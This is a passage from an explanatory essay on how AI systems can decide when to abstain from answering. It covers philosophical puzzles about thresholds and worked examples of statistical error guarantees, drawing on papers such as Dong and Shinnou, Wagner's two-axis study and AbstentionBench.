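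This is the reference class problem. It arises when an individual belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts this definition from a 2007 paper by the philosopher Alan Hájek. Using only identical cases would avoid choosing between classes, but there usually aren't any. Any wider class includes cases that differ in some respect, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore.

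Roth and Tolbert illustrate it with Alfred, one of 1,000 people at a rodeo where only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person who is both. The probability that he failed to pay is 0.99 judging by the whole crowd, 0.1 judging by the Scouts and 0.33 judging by the Canadians. (The exact figures happen to clear him. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, so with only ten someone must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. With eleven payers the puzzle stands.)

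Some choices of class are plainly bad. The historian John Hope Franklin, a black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, recalled that a white woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were. But the attendants all wore uniforms, so she had ignored a far better guide than race. A system makes a similar mistake when it judges a question only by its broad subject, even though the wording shows much more. In Alfred's case, there is no such clearly better guide.

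Calling p a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't help much. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, a 2023 reply to the philosopher Fuller, points out that one still has to know which objective considerations should constrain the belief.

Roth and Tolbert themselves reply that the problem shrinks when a system makes many predictions. They call a model consistent with a class if its average prediction there matches the observed average to within a small margin. Two models could both be consistent with every class anyone has checked and still disagree about a large share of cases, but one can then check the class of cases where they disagree.

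Suppose two methods of estimating an AI system's confidence both match its accuracy on questions about transport and on questions about small towns. On 800 questions, most of them about rural buses, the first method's average estimate is 0.85 and the second's is 0.60. The system answers 62% of them correctly, with a standard error below two percentage points, so the first method is wrong there and the developer can correct it. Repeating this process removes any large disagreement that the data can reveal, without anyone having to decide whether a question about rural buses "really" belongs under transport or small towns.

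A designer choosing a rule for thousands of questions faces this easier version, but the visitor doesn't, because he is asking about one bus on one evening. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for him. The next section discusses a related result, that no method can guarantee an error rate for every individual case.

### Buridan's ass

A system might fail to choose at all, like the ass in an old puzzle that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, turned the puzzle into a mathematical argument by assuming that the ass's position at any later time varies continuously with its starting point. An ass that starts at either bale stays there. By continuity, for any given length of time, including the time it takes to starve, some starting point in between leaves the ass at neither bale.

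Lamport concluded that no physical device can guarantee a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. A driver deciding whether to cross the tracks before a train has this problem. Telling him to stop whenever he is unsure doesn't solve it, because he must then decide whether he is unsure, and that decision also has borderline cases. An AI system likewise has limited time to choose between answering and abstaining, and the confidence it bases that choice on seems to be continuous.

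In practice, the principle hardly affects abstention. Lamport explains that a computer normally works from inputs that are already discrete, since each stored bit is a voltage in one of two separate ranges. A confidence figure in memory has one of a finite number of values, so comparing it with a threshold takes a fixed number of steps. If the two are equal, the code only needs a rule for ties, such as abstaining.

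The difficulty returns when a signal arrives from outside at an arbitrary moment and the computer reads it partway through a change, for example at 2.5 volts when only 0 and 5 volts have a meaning. Lamport thought that some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. But in a well-designed circuit, the chance that it has not settled on either level falls exponentially with the time allowed. If the chance fell tenfold with every nanosecond, ten extra nanoseconds would make it ten billion times smaller. The remaining risk is common to all computers and is not specific to abstaining.

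A language model that reasons at length before it replies may dither in a more ordinary way, by repeatedly reversing its decision. A developer can limit the number of words it uses to reason and make it abstain when it reaches the limit. Lamport's objection to the driver's default doesn't apply here, because a word count is a whole number and has either reached the limit or not.

### Belief as confidence above a threshold

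Philosophers have argued over thresholds for belief as well as for speech. Dorst's *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* defends the Lockean thesis that a person must believe a claim if and only if they are sufficiently confident of it. An obvious objection is that any exact threshold is arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason to set it at 0.9 rather than 0.89.

Dorst derives the threshold from the value of being right. Suppose a true belief is worth T, a false belief is worth F (a negative number), and suspending judgement is worth 0. By the same calculation as for answering, believing a claim is worthwhile when confidence in it is above −F/(T − F). With T = 1 and F = −L, the threshold is L/(1 + L), the same as in the exam. *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* (2025) calls the general formula the Easwaran-Dorst theorem, since Easwaran had proved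 it earlier.

The arbitrariness now lies in T and F, which Dorst connects with William James's two commandments, to seek truth and to avoid error. Balancing them is a value judgement. The balance can also vary with the claim and the context, and Dorst argues that the threshold should vary with it.

T and F measure only accuracy, but the resident's decision about the bus also depends on the price of a room and the length of a walk. She can therefore believe the bus leaves at 11.40 and still send the visitor to the timetable. Dorst notes that people say "I think it will" about a 70% chance of rain, so someone can honestly say "I think" while having considerable doubt.

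### A hundred claims at 0.99

In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. Someone with a belief threshold of 0.95 believes that each ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win. These beliefs can't all be true. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* lists two drawbacks of the Lockean thesis that this lottery paradox reveals: a person can believe two claims without believing their conjunction, and can hold beliefs that are inconsistent with one another.

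A chatbot has the same difficulty with long answers. Suppose it drafts a report containing 100 independent claims, each with a confidence of 0.99. Every claim passes a threshold of 0.95, but the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the claims instead all come from a single source that is either right or wrong throughout, the probability is 0.99. For the 100 lottery tickets, it is 0. The confidence in each claim is the same in all three cases, so a threshold applied to each claim separately can't distinguish them.

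Whether the system should give the long answer depends on whether its errors count separately or together. If each wrong claim loses 19 points, a claim with 0.99 confidence earns 0.99 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.8 points on average, and a report of 100 such claims earns 80. The system should write the whole report and expect one mistake. But if the claims are steps in a set of instructions, and one wrong step ruins the result, the system needs 0.95 confidence that every step is right. With 100 steps at 0.99 each, it has only 0.37. It would need about 0.9995 confidence in each step to give all 100. At 0.99 per step, it could give at most five.

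### Leitgeb's stability theory

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has tried to keep the Lockean thesis without the paradox. According to Staffel, Leitgeb's stability theory addresses the challenge of keeping the thesis, with a threshold above one half, while requiring that beliefs be consistent and closed under conjunction and that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Leitgeb does this by letting the threshold depend on the person's probabilities.

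The strongest thing a person believes has to be stable, meaning that it would remain more likely than not no matter what they learned, as long as what they learned was compatible with it. With a finite list of possibilities, a belief that rules out some of them is stable if each remaining possibility is more probable than all the excluded ones combined.

Suppose the resident gives 11.40 a probability of 0.72, 11.20 a probability of 0.20 and 11.00 a probability of 0.08. "11.40" is stable because 0.72 is more than 0.28, and "11.40 or 11.20" is stable because 0.20 is more than 0.08. But the theory does not allow a threshold of 0.80. At that threshold she would believe both "11.40 or 11.20", which has a probability of 0.92, and "11.40 or 11.00", which has a probability of 0.80. Together they imply 11.40, which she would not believe because its probability is only 0.72. The theory rules out every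 threshold above 0.72 and up to 0.80 for this same, non-arbitrary reason.

Leitgeb's theory still leaves a choice between the stable beliefs, and Staffel notes that his work of 2014 and 2015 doesn't specify how the context sets the threshold. The theory can also be very demanding. In the lottery, no ticket is more likely to win than the excluded tickets combined, however few are excluded, so nobody may believe that any particular ticket will lose. If the system considers every combination of true and false among the 100 independent claims, then apart from certainties it may believe only that they are not all false. If it considers one claim at a time, it may believe each of them, because 0.99 is more than 0.01.

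Douven and Rott report that Rott had criticised the theory as too sceptical. He calculated how often a randomly chosen set of probabilities would lead to an informative set of beliefs, and found that this happened much more often under a similar theory by Lin and Kelly.

The more basic limitation for abstention is that the permitted thresholds depend only on probabilities. If the price of a room doubled, the resident would have more reason to tell the visitor to check the timetable, but her stable beliefs would stay the same.

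## Setting a threshold from data with an error guarantee

A developer who can't say how much harm an error does may still know what error rate is tolerable, such as at most 5% of the answers a system gives. The section on costs turned such a limit into a threshold by assuming that the confidence figures were true probabilities. A developer who doubts them can instead test the system on questions with known answers and count the wrong answers it gives at each threshold.

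### Computing a threshold

Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe such a method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. The description below uses confidence instead of their uncertainty scores.

1. Choose the tolerated selective risk r, here 5%, and the acceptable chance δ that the true risk exceeds r after all, here also 5%.
2. Collect a *calibration set* of questions with known answers that resemble the questions the system will meet.
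3. Record the system's confidence in each answer and whether the answer is correct.
4. For each candidate threshold, count the answers above it and the errors among them, and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is at most r. If no threshold qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.
6. Check the chosen threshold on separate questions.

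The bound in step 4, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, allows for the possibility that a low observed error rate was luck. With 4 errors in 200 answers, the bound is 4.5%, because a system with a true error rate of 4.5% would make 4 or fewer errors only 5% of the time. The table applies the bound to an invented calibration set of 500 questions.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
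|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 10.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, only 4.0% of the answers were wrong, but the true error rate could easily be above 5%, so the method uses 0.9 instead. This works even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, as long as they are generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

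Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so a developer who tests four thresholds and picks the most convenient has four chances to be misled. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by four, but the bounds for the two strictest thresholds then rise to 6.2% and 5.5%, and no threshold qualifies. A less conservative remedy is to fix the order of the tests in advance, start with 0.95 and stop at the first threshold that fails. This accepts a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance. The bounds in the table therefore still apply, and 0.9 still qualifies. The developer can also choose a threshold on one set of questions and compute a single bound for it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), on a system that checks mathematical answers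 with proof software, proves one guarantee by dividing the allowed chance of error and another by using separate data.

Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided among them. But their published algorithm tries every confidence value in the calibration set at the full δ and keeps the lowest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. They describe this as testing in a fixed order, but it doesn't stop at the first failure, so their proof doesn't cover it. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans thresholds in a similar way and disclaims any such guarantee.

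In practice, the scan mostly kept errors within the limit. Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models, all fairly small and old, and measured confidence by how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning. They split each question set into random halves 100 times, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. The table shows some of the results with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Model and question set | Error rate if it answers everything | Target | Error rate among test answers | Share answered | Splits with no valid threshold |
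|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 8.8% | 5% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 10% | 9.0% | 61% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 10% | 7.1% | 13% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 5% | 5.5% | 4% | 86 |

In the last row, the 14 splits that produced a threshold had an average error rate above the target. This alone doesn't refute a guarantee of this type, because the system made no errors in the 86 splits without a threshold, and those count as successes. But a threshold that qualifies in only 14 of 100 splits probably qualified by luck, which is a good reason not to skip step 6.

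The result also depends on the choice of bound. With Hoeffding's bound, which is simpler but looser, Qwen2.5-14B had no valid threshold for the 5% target on TriviaQA in any of the 100 splits.

Some abstention is unavoidable if a system makes more errors than the target allows. Suppose it would get a share μ of all questions wrong. Even if it withheld only wrong answers, it would have to withhold a share w large enough to make (μ − w)/(1 − w) at most r, which means

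w ≥ (μ − r)/(1 − r).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives this limit and applies it to a model that makes errors on 24% of its cases. To meet a target of 10%, the model must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases. For Vicuna-13B, in the third row of the table, the minimum is 27%, but it abstained on 87%. Most of the difference arises because its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, which more calibration data would not fix.

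### The chance of releasing a wrong answer

An early method of this kind for language models, from *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), limited a different error rate. It had Gemini Pro answer a question, sampled ten more answers, and had the model count how many of them agreed with the first. It used that count as the confidence score. "Conformal" methods derive guarantees from past cases without assuming any particular distribution, as long as the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

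Their rule is easy to state. Let n be the number of calibration questions and k the number on which the system would give a wrong answer at some threshold. The system uses the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r.

This treats the next question as if the system were certain to get it wrong. With 99 calibration questions and r = 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. The chance that a new question receives a wrong answer is then at most 10%, averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. An unlucky set can still give a threshold for which the chance is above 10%.

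The denominator for the chance of releasing a wrong answer includes the questions on which the system abstains. If the system answers only 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets 40 of them wrong, that chance is 4%, while its selective risk is 40%. A company that counts complaints per thousand enquiries may care about the 4%, but anyone reading one of the 100 answers should care about the 40%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues made their choice because raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers released, which makes the lowest safe threshold easy to find. Raising it can, however, increase selective risk, as it did between 0.6 and 0.75 in the ten invented questions. They point out that Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method for limiting selective risk searched for the threshold by repeated halving and could therefore miss a valid one. Much of the later work, including Dong and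 Shinnou's method and *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025), still limits selective risk despite the extra testing this requires.

A better confidence score lets a system meet the same error guarantee while abstaining less often. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested two scores on questions about when a person could have visited a place, with a 10% error target and 3,200 calibration questions. The system abstained on 12% of questions with a version of the agreement score, and on 22% with the probability the model gave to its own wording. The share of wrong answers released was about 8% with both scores.

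These experiments also needed a rule for when an answer counts as wrong. A word-overlap measure made no mistakes on 100 TriviaQA answers but misjudged 13 out of 100 on the questions about visits, where answers are longer. The researchers instead had the model rate how similar two answers were and accepted ratings of 7 or more out of 10, which reduced the mistakes to four. Dong and Shinnou likewise counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. So an error guarantee for free-form answers can depend on a second threshold, used in grading, and changing it changes which answers count toward the "5% wrong".

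### The price of finer domains

A developer with 300 labelled answers and no errors among them can be fairly sure that the system is reliable on questions of that kind. When there are no errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, this bound is about 1.0%. If the developer sorts the same answers into ten domains of 30, the bound in each domain is about 9.5%, so the answers are enough to support a 5% error limit for the whole set but not for any single domain. To get a 1.0% bound in each domain, the developer would need 3,000 answers without an error, 300 in each. With only 30 per domain, being 95% sure of all ten bounds at once raises each of them from 9.5% to about 16%.

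The pooled figure has a weakness too, because it can obscure one bad domain. If each of ten domains supplies a tenth of the answers, an overall error rate of 1.0% could mean a 10% error rate in one domain and no errors in the other nine. But testing that domain separately gives the developer a figure of 9.5%, which is hardly better, so with this little data, sorting the answers by domain reveals almost nothing new about the worst one.

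### Why no guarantee covers every question

The finest possible sorting would give each question its own domain. Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) examined how close a method can come to this in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They studied methods that give a range instead of a single answer, such as "between 11.20 and 11.50", and guarantee that the range misses the truth with probability at most r. "Distribution-free" means the guarantee must hold for any relation between inputs and answers.

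Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, had already studied the strictest version, in which the guarantee holds for each individual input. If inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input comes up twice, the ranges must be infinitely long on average, and a range that contains every possible time is no more informative to the visitor than "I don't know".

The four authors asked whether it would help to weaken the requirement to an error rate of at most r in every group that makes up at least a share s of all cases. They proved that the ranges then can't be shorter, on average, than the shortest ranges with an overall error rate of r × s. For an error rate of 10% in every group that contains at least 1% of the cases, the ranges have to be at least as long, on average, as if the target were 0.1% for the whole population. Roughly, this is because "every group" includes the group where all the errors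 fall. If errors make up 0.2% of all cases and all fall in a group that makes up 1%, the error rate in that group is 20%.

The same difficulty affects abstention. Suppose one question in 1,000 belongs to an unknown kind that the system always gets wrong. There is a 74% chance that a calibration set of 300 contains no such question, in which case the results look the same as if the system were right about everything. A rule that had to protect every question in both situations would have to abstain almost always.

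To get a more useful guarantee, the developer has to add something that the data don't supply. One option is to assume that similar questions have similar error rates, which requires deciding what makes questions similar. The other is to name the groups that matter and ask for a guarantee only in those. A guarantee for ten named groups is a modest demand compared with one for "every group of at least 1%", but someone has to choose the groups.

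### Abstaining well in overlapping groups

The named groups can overlap, as "transport" and "small towns" did in the previous section, which had no general rule for choosing between them. In *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, Casacuberta and Kanade avoid that choice for yes-or-no questions by building one classifier that does well in all the groups.

They start from a *base class* of simple rules, such as small decision trees. For each group, they compare their classifier with the best abstaining classifier that can be built from the base class, which may differ between groups. Their classifier must make almost no errors overall, and in each group it can abstain only slightly more often than the best one for that group.

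The classifier uses a predictor trained to estimate the probability that the answer is "yes". The estimates must be calibrated overall, and their average must match the true average in every region that a group and a base rule pick out together. For a small tolerance ε, the classifier says "no" when the estimate is at most ε, "yes" when it is at least 1 − ε, and abstains in between. Suppose a base rule says "yes" to some transport questions and is right every time. The predictor's average estimate for those questions must then be close to 1, so the classifier will also answer nearly all of them.

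This leaves several things to specify:

- **The groups.** A group that nobody lists gets no guarantee of its own.
- **The base class.** The standards use only rules that never say "yes" wrongly or never say "no" wrongly. If the base class has no informative rule of this sort, the standard is to abstain on everything, and any classifier meets it.
- **The tolerance.** ε is a share of all cases, so it weighs more heavily on small groups. With ε = 1%, a group that makes up 5% of cases could have an error rate of 20%.

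Someone has to choose the penalties for errors and abstentions, but can do so after training. Casacuberta and Kanade train a single predictor and convert its estimates into decisions once they know the penalties. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for abstaining, the system abstains when the estimated probability of "yes" is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the penalty for abstaining is instead 0.3 when the truth is "yes" and 0.1 when it is "no", the system abstains between 0.125 and 0.75. On artificial data with the first set of penalties, the average penalty was 0.088, compared with 0.098 for decision trees trained for those penalties.

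### When a higher threshold does not reduce error

All of this depends on confidence being higher for answers that are more likely to be right. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising a threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining answers. For any two confidence levels a and b, with a below b, the answers between a and b must be no more accurate on average than the answers above b. This follows because removing a band of answers lowers the average accuracy only if the band was more accurate than what remains. Doku calls a violation of the condition an *inversion zone*. An inversion zone caused the rise in selective risk in the ten invented questions.

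Doku acknowledges that the condition nearly restates what confidence is supposed to mean. The experiments are more informative because they suggest when the condition fails. One set used MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings, and measured how far predicted ratings were from real ones. Confidence was the number of earlier ratings available for the user or the film. In one test the users were new, and in another the model trained on early ratings and predicted later ones. The table gives the typical error, in rating points, after the system withheld its least confident predictions.

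| Share withheld | New users | Later ratings | Later ratings, withheld at random | Later ratings, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.028 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.026 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.024 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.025 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.028 | 1.001 |

For new users, each further abstention improved the remaining predictions. For later ratings, withholding more than 10% of predictions made the rest worse, and at 25% they were worse than with no abstention. Doku attributes this to the confidence measure, a count of old ratings, which shows where data are missing but not whose taste has changed. Confidence based on how closely five separately trained models agreed, shown in the last column, worked much better.

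Doku also tried to repair the count-based rule by recalibrating it on recent ratings. The average error at 15% abstention was 1.032 with recalibration and 1.028 without. New thresholds can't help much if confidence ranks the predictions in the wrong order.

Some inversions have a simpler cause. In online advertising data, a hand-tuned score gave its "low confidence" group a higher purchase rate (9.3%) than its "medium" group (6.9%), and the inversion disappeared when Doku fitted the score to data. In 10,000 hospital cases, the task was to assign each patient to a course of care. Accuracy rose steadily from 35% with no threshold to 99% at a threshold of 0.95, but at that threshold the system decided fewer than 1% of the cases.

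The evidence for the failure is limited. Doku says it comes mainly from the one film dataset, and the differences are around a hundredth of a rating point. They are still larger than the variation under random withholding, which suggests they aren't just noise. A developer can run the same check on any calibration set by sorting answers into confidence bands and comparing their accuracy.

### When the questions change

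The guarantees in this section assume that questions come from the same population as the calibration set. If the population changes, which is called *distribution shift*, the calibration data no longer justify the threshold. Suppose a system has a selective risk of 5%, and then a tenth of the answers it gives concern a new bus company that it knows nothing about. If it answers those questions confidently but always wrongly, its selective risk rises to 14.5%, and the increase can't be detected from the old calibration data.

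The outcome isn't always that bad. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about short videos, first with up to 18 still frames from each video and then with only 6. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect a lack of evidence. Still, a fixed threshold partly worked, because coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% while the error rate among the model's answers stayed at about 9%. With only about 160 answers left, that error rate has a standard error of more than two percentage points, so the test can't rule out a moderate increase.

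Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, prove that abstaining can limit the loss from unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution" (OOD), inputs. Their method needs the new inputs but not their correct answers. It fits a classifier to the training data, then considers every other classifier of the same family that fits those data equally well. Where these disagree with the first, the training data don't determine the correct answer. The method chooses its abstentions to minimize the worst-case loss, meaning the loss if the least favourable of these classifiers is the true one.

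If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, the expected loss per question is at most

c × D + 2d log₂(3n)/n,

where D measures how far the new inputs differ from the training inputs, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. The number of training examples is n, and d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. With c = 0.2 and D = 0.1, the shift adds at most 0.02 to the loss, which is what it would cost to abstain on exactly the unfamiliar tenth of the inputs. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the second term adds about 0.03.

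This recovers a limit on total cost, not the 5% limit on selective risk. It also assumes that the training labels contain no mistakes, that the true rule belongs to the known family, and that the rule hasn't changed. If the bus company changes its timetable, the same questions have different right answers, so the bound no longer applies. Large language models are also so flexible that the second term would normally be too large to be useful.

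Without such assumptions, a developer has to keep collecting labelled answers for as long as the system is in use. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives an upper bound on selective risk that stays valid however often it is checked, so an operator can check it after every new batch and tighten the threshold or stop the system when the bound passes the limit.

Two firms could therefore run the same model with the same 5% error limit and get different thresholds, because one calibrated on pharmacists' questions and the other on pub-quiz questions. Each firm can defend its threshold by showing the counts, but it still chose the 5% limit and whose questions to count. The choice of questions can matter as much as the limit, since easy questions in the calibration set lower the threshold for hard ones, as the ten sums did earlier for the ibuprofen question. The method replaces the choice of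 a threshold with the choice of a tolerated error rate and a population, which a firm can justify more easily than a figure like 0.9.

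## Different reasons for not answering

A system can be equally unsure about four questions for four different reasons. Suppose its confidence in its best answer to each question is 0.5.

| Question | Why the system is unsure | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| When did the town's old bridge open? | It lacks a fact that the town archive has | "I don't know, but the archive will" |
| Will this coin land heads? | The outcome is random | "The chance is 50%" |
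| Which British king opened the bridge in 1890? | The premise is false | "Britain had a queen in 1890" |
| My dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. What dose is that? | The dog's weight is missing | "How much does she weigh?" |

The dog question is a version of one that *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses to introduce the problem. With a threshold of 0.75, the system replies "I don't know" to all four questions, but that is the best reply only to the first.

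The reason for not answering determines whether the system should ask the user a question. The exam gives 1 point for a correct answer and −3 for an error, so answering at a confidence of 0.5 loses 1 point on average. Suppose each question to the user loses 0.1 points. If learning the dog's weight raises the system's confidence to 0.99, asking and then answering earns 0.99 − 0.01 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.86 points on average. Nothing the user could say about the coin would help, so asking about it loses 0.1 points.

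No name can be a correct answer to the question about the king, so the true p is 0. A question is *answerable* if it has a correct answer that the system could give from the information available. If a is the probability that a question is answerable and c is the probability that the system answers an answerable question correctly, then p = a × c. A threshold on the true p would handle false premises too, but the usual measures of confidence mostly reflect c.

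Combining several signals into one number doesn't necessarily help. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, averaged how consistently a model answered, how stable its answer was when the question was reworded, and how much of the answer appeared in the supplied documents. On ten questions where two documents contradicted each other, GPT-4o still answered seven. It had picked one document and consistently repeated that document's claim, so all three signals were high.

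### Correctness and answerability

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured the two factors separately. He sorted questions into those a model answers correctly, those it answers wrongly although an answer exists, and those that are unanswerable. He tested five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Most were tested on 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, a public test set. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly.

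One score was answer confidence, based on the probability a model assigned to the words of its answer. The other was an answerability score from a probe of the model's internal activity before it answered. The table gives the average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on a standardised scale.

| Type of question | Answer confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
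| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Neither score is enough alone. Confidence hardly distinguishes wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions, so a threshold that keeps out the unanswerable questions also withholds many right answers. The answerability score hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The other four models showed much the same pattern. Given a random answerable question and a random unanswerable one, a classifier trained on confidence ranked them correctly 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% for the probe.

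Wagner points out that the probe's figures on SelfAware make it look better than it is. The dataset's unanswerable questions are often philosophical, and a classifier that only looked at which words a question contained scored 87%. He therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which have a false premise. The probe's score fell to between 69% and 73%, compared with 50% to 58% for trained classifiers using confidence and 59% for the word-based one. Asking the models directly whether a premise was false worked at most 67% of the time.

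This weakness affects what a model does when told to check premises. Llama-3.1-8B, given that instruction, challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound ones, and at one point denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated least answerable, and the model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the share of justified challenges rose from 56% to 75%, which is less than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner describes.

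### A rule with two thresholds

Under Wagner's rule, the system answers a question only if the answerability score and the confidence each reach a separate threshold. He allows it to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that it would get wrong.

He trains the scores and chooses both thresholds on one part of the data, then freezes them and counts errors on a second part. He computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each error rate, so both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rule answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions, which gives an upper bound of 7%, and 3 of the 18 questions the model would get wrong, which gives an upper bound of 38%. Both bounds are within the limits, so the rule is certified for that model.

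A third part of the data gives the coverage. Wagner defines coverage as the share of the model's correct answers that the system gives, which differs from the definition used so far. In the table, a tick marks certified rules. The last column shows a rule that learns to combine the two scores into one number and applies a single threshold to it.

| Model | Confidence only | Answerability only | Two thresholds | Combined score |
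|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% ✓ | 50% | 62% | 88% ✓ |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 12% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% ✓ | 55% ✓ | 100% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% ✓ | 44% ✓ | 75% ✓ | 81% ✓ |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 35% ✓ | 47% ✓ | 47% |

The two-threshold rule did best on the largest model, and on Llama-3.1-8B it more than doubled the coverage of confidence alone. But the 75% figure for Llama represents only 12 correct answers out of 16. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the rule was certified for Llama in 68 of them, with an average coverage of 59%. The two-threshold rule was certified for only two models, while each single threshold was certified for three. Wagner writes that no other rule was certified for the 14-billion-parameter model, but his table shows that answerability alone was.

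The limits are lenient too. Suppose Llama faces 100 answerable questions, of which it would get 42 right, and 100 unanswerable ones. At 75% coverage, a rule that reached both limits would give about 32 right answers and 29 wrong ones, and would also answer about 15 of the unanswerable questions. Stricter limits on wrong answers failed for every model, partly because there were so few questions.

Wagner does not claim that every single-number combination must fail, and the combined score did slightly better than two thresholds on Llama. In theory, one number should be enough for deciding whether to answer. If a wrong answer loses L_W points and answering an unanswerable question loses L_U, the expected score from answering is

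a·c − a·(1 − c)·L_W − (1 − a)·L_U,

and the system should answer when this is above zero. With a and c both at 0.9 and both penalties at 3, the result is 0.24, so it should answer. If L_U is 9, the result is −0.36 and it should abstain.

According to Wagner, the advantage of two thresholds is that the two error rates can be reported separately, but his table also gives both rates for the combined score. A more useful advantage is that two thresholds show which test a question failed. The system needs to know this to choose between looking something up and correcting a premise.

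### Six reasons in AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled a much larger test from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and answerable ones for comparison. They group the reasons for abstaining into six scenarios:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has an agreed answer, and further details wouldn't help.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something incorrect.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
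- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the background lacks a necessary detail.
- **Underspecified intent:** the question doesn't make clear what the user wants.

AbstentionBench counts any reply that avoids a definite answer as an abstention. Asking for the dog's weight therefore scores the same as saying "I don't know", so a high score doesn't mean that a model chose the right kind of reply. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test also has no category for questions that have an answer but are too hard for the model, such as a very difficult mathematics problem. The paper's model treats such problems as a reason to abstain, which AbstentionBench counts as a mistake.

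Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and found that larger versions of Llama abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Most surprisingly, on questions that called for abstention, two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. Its reasoning often expressed doubt but still ended in a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention.

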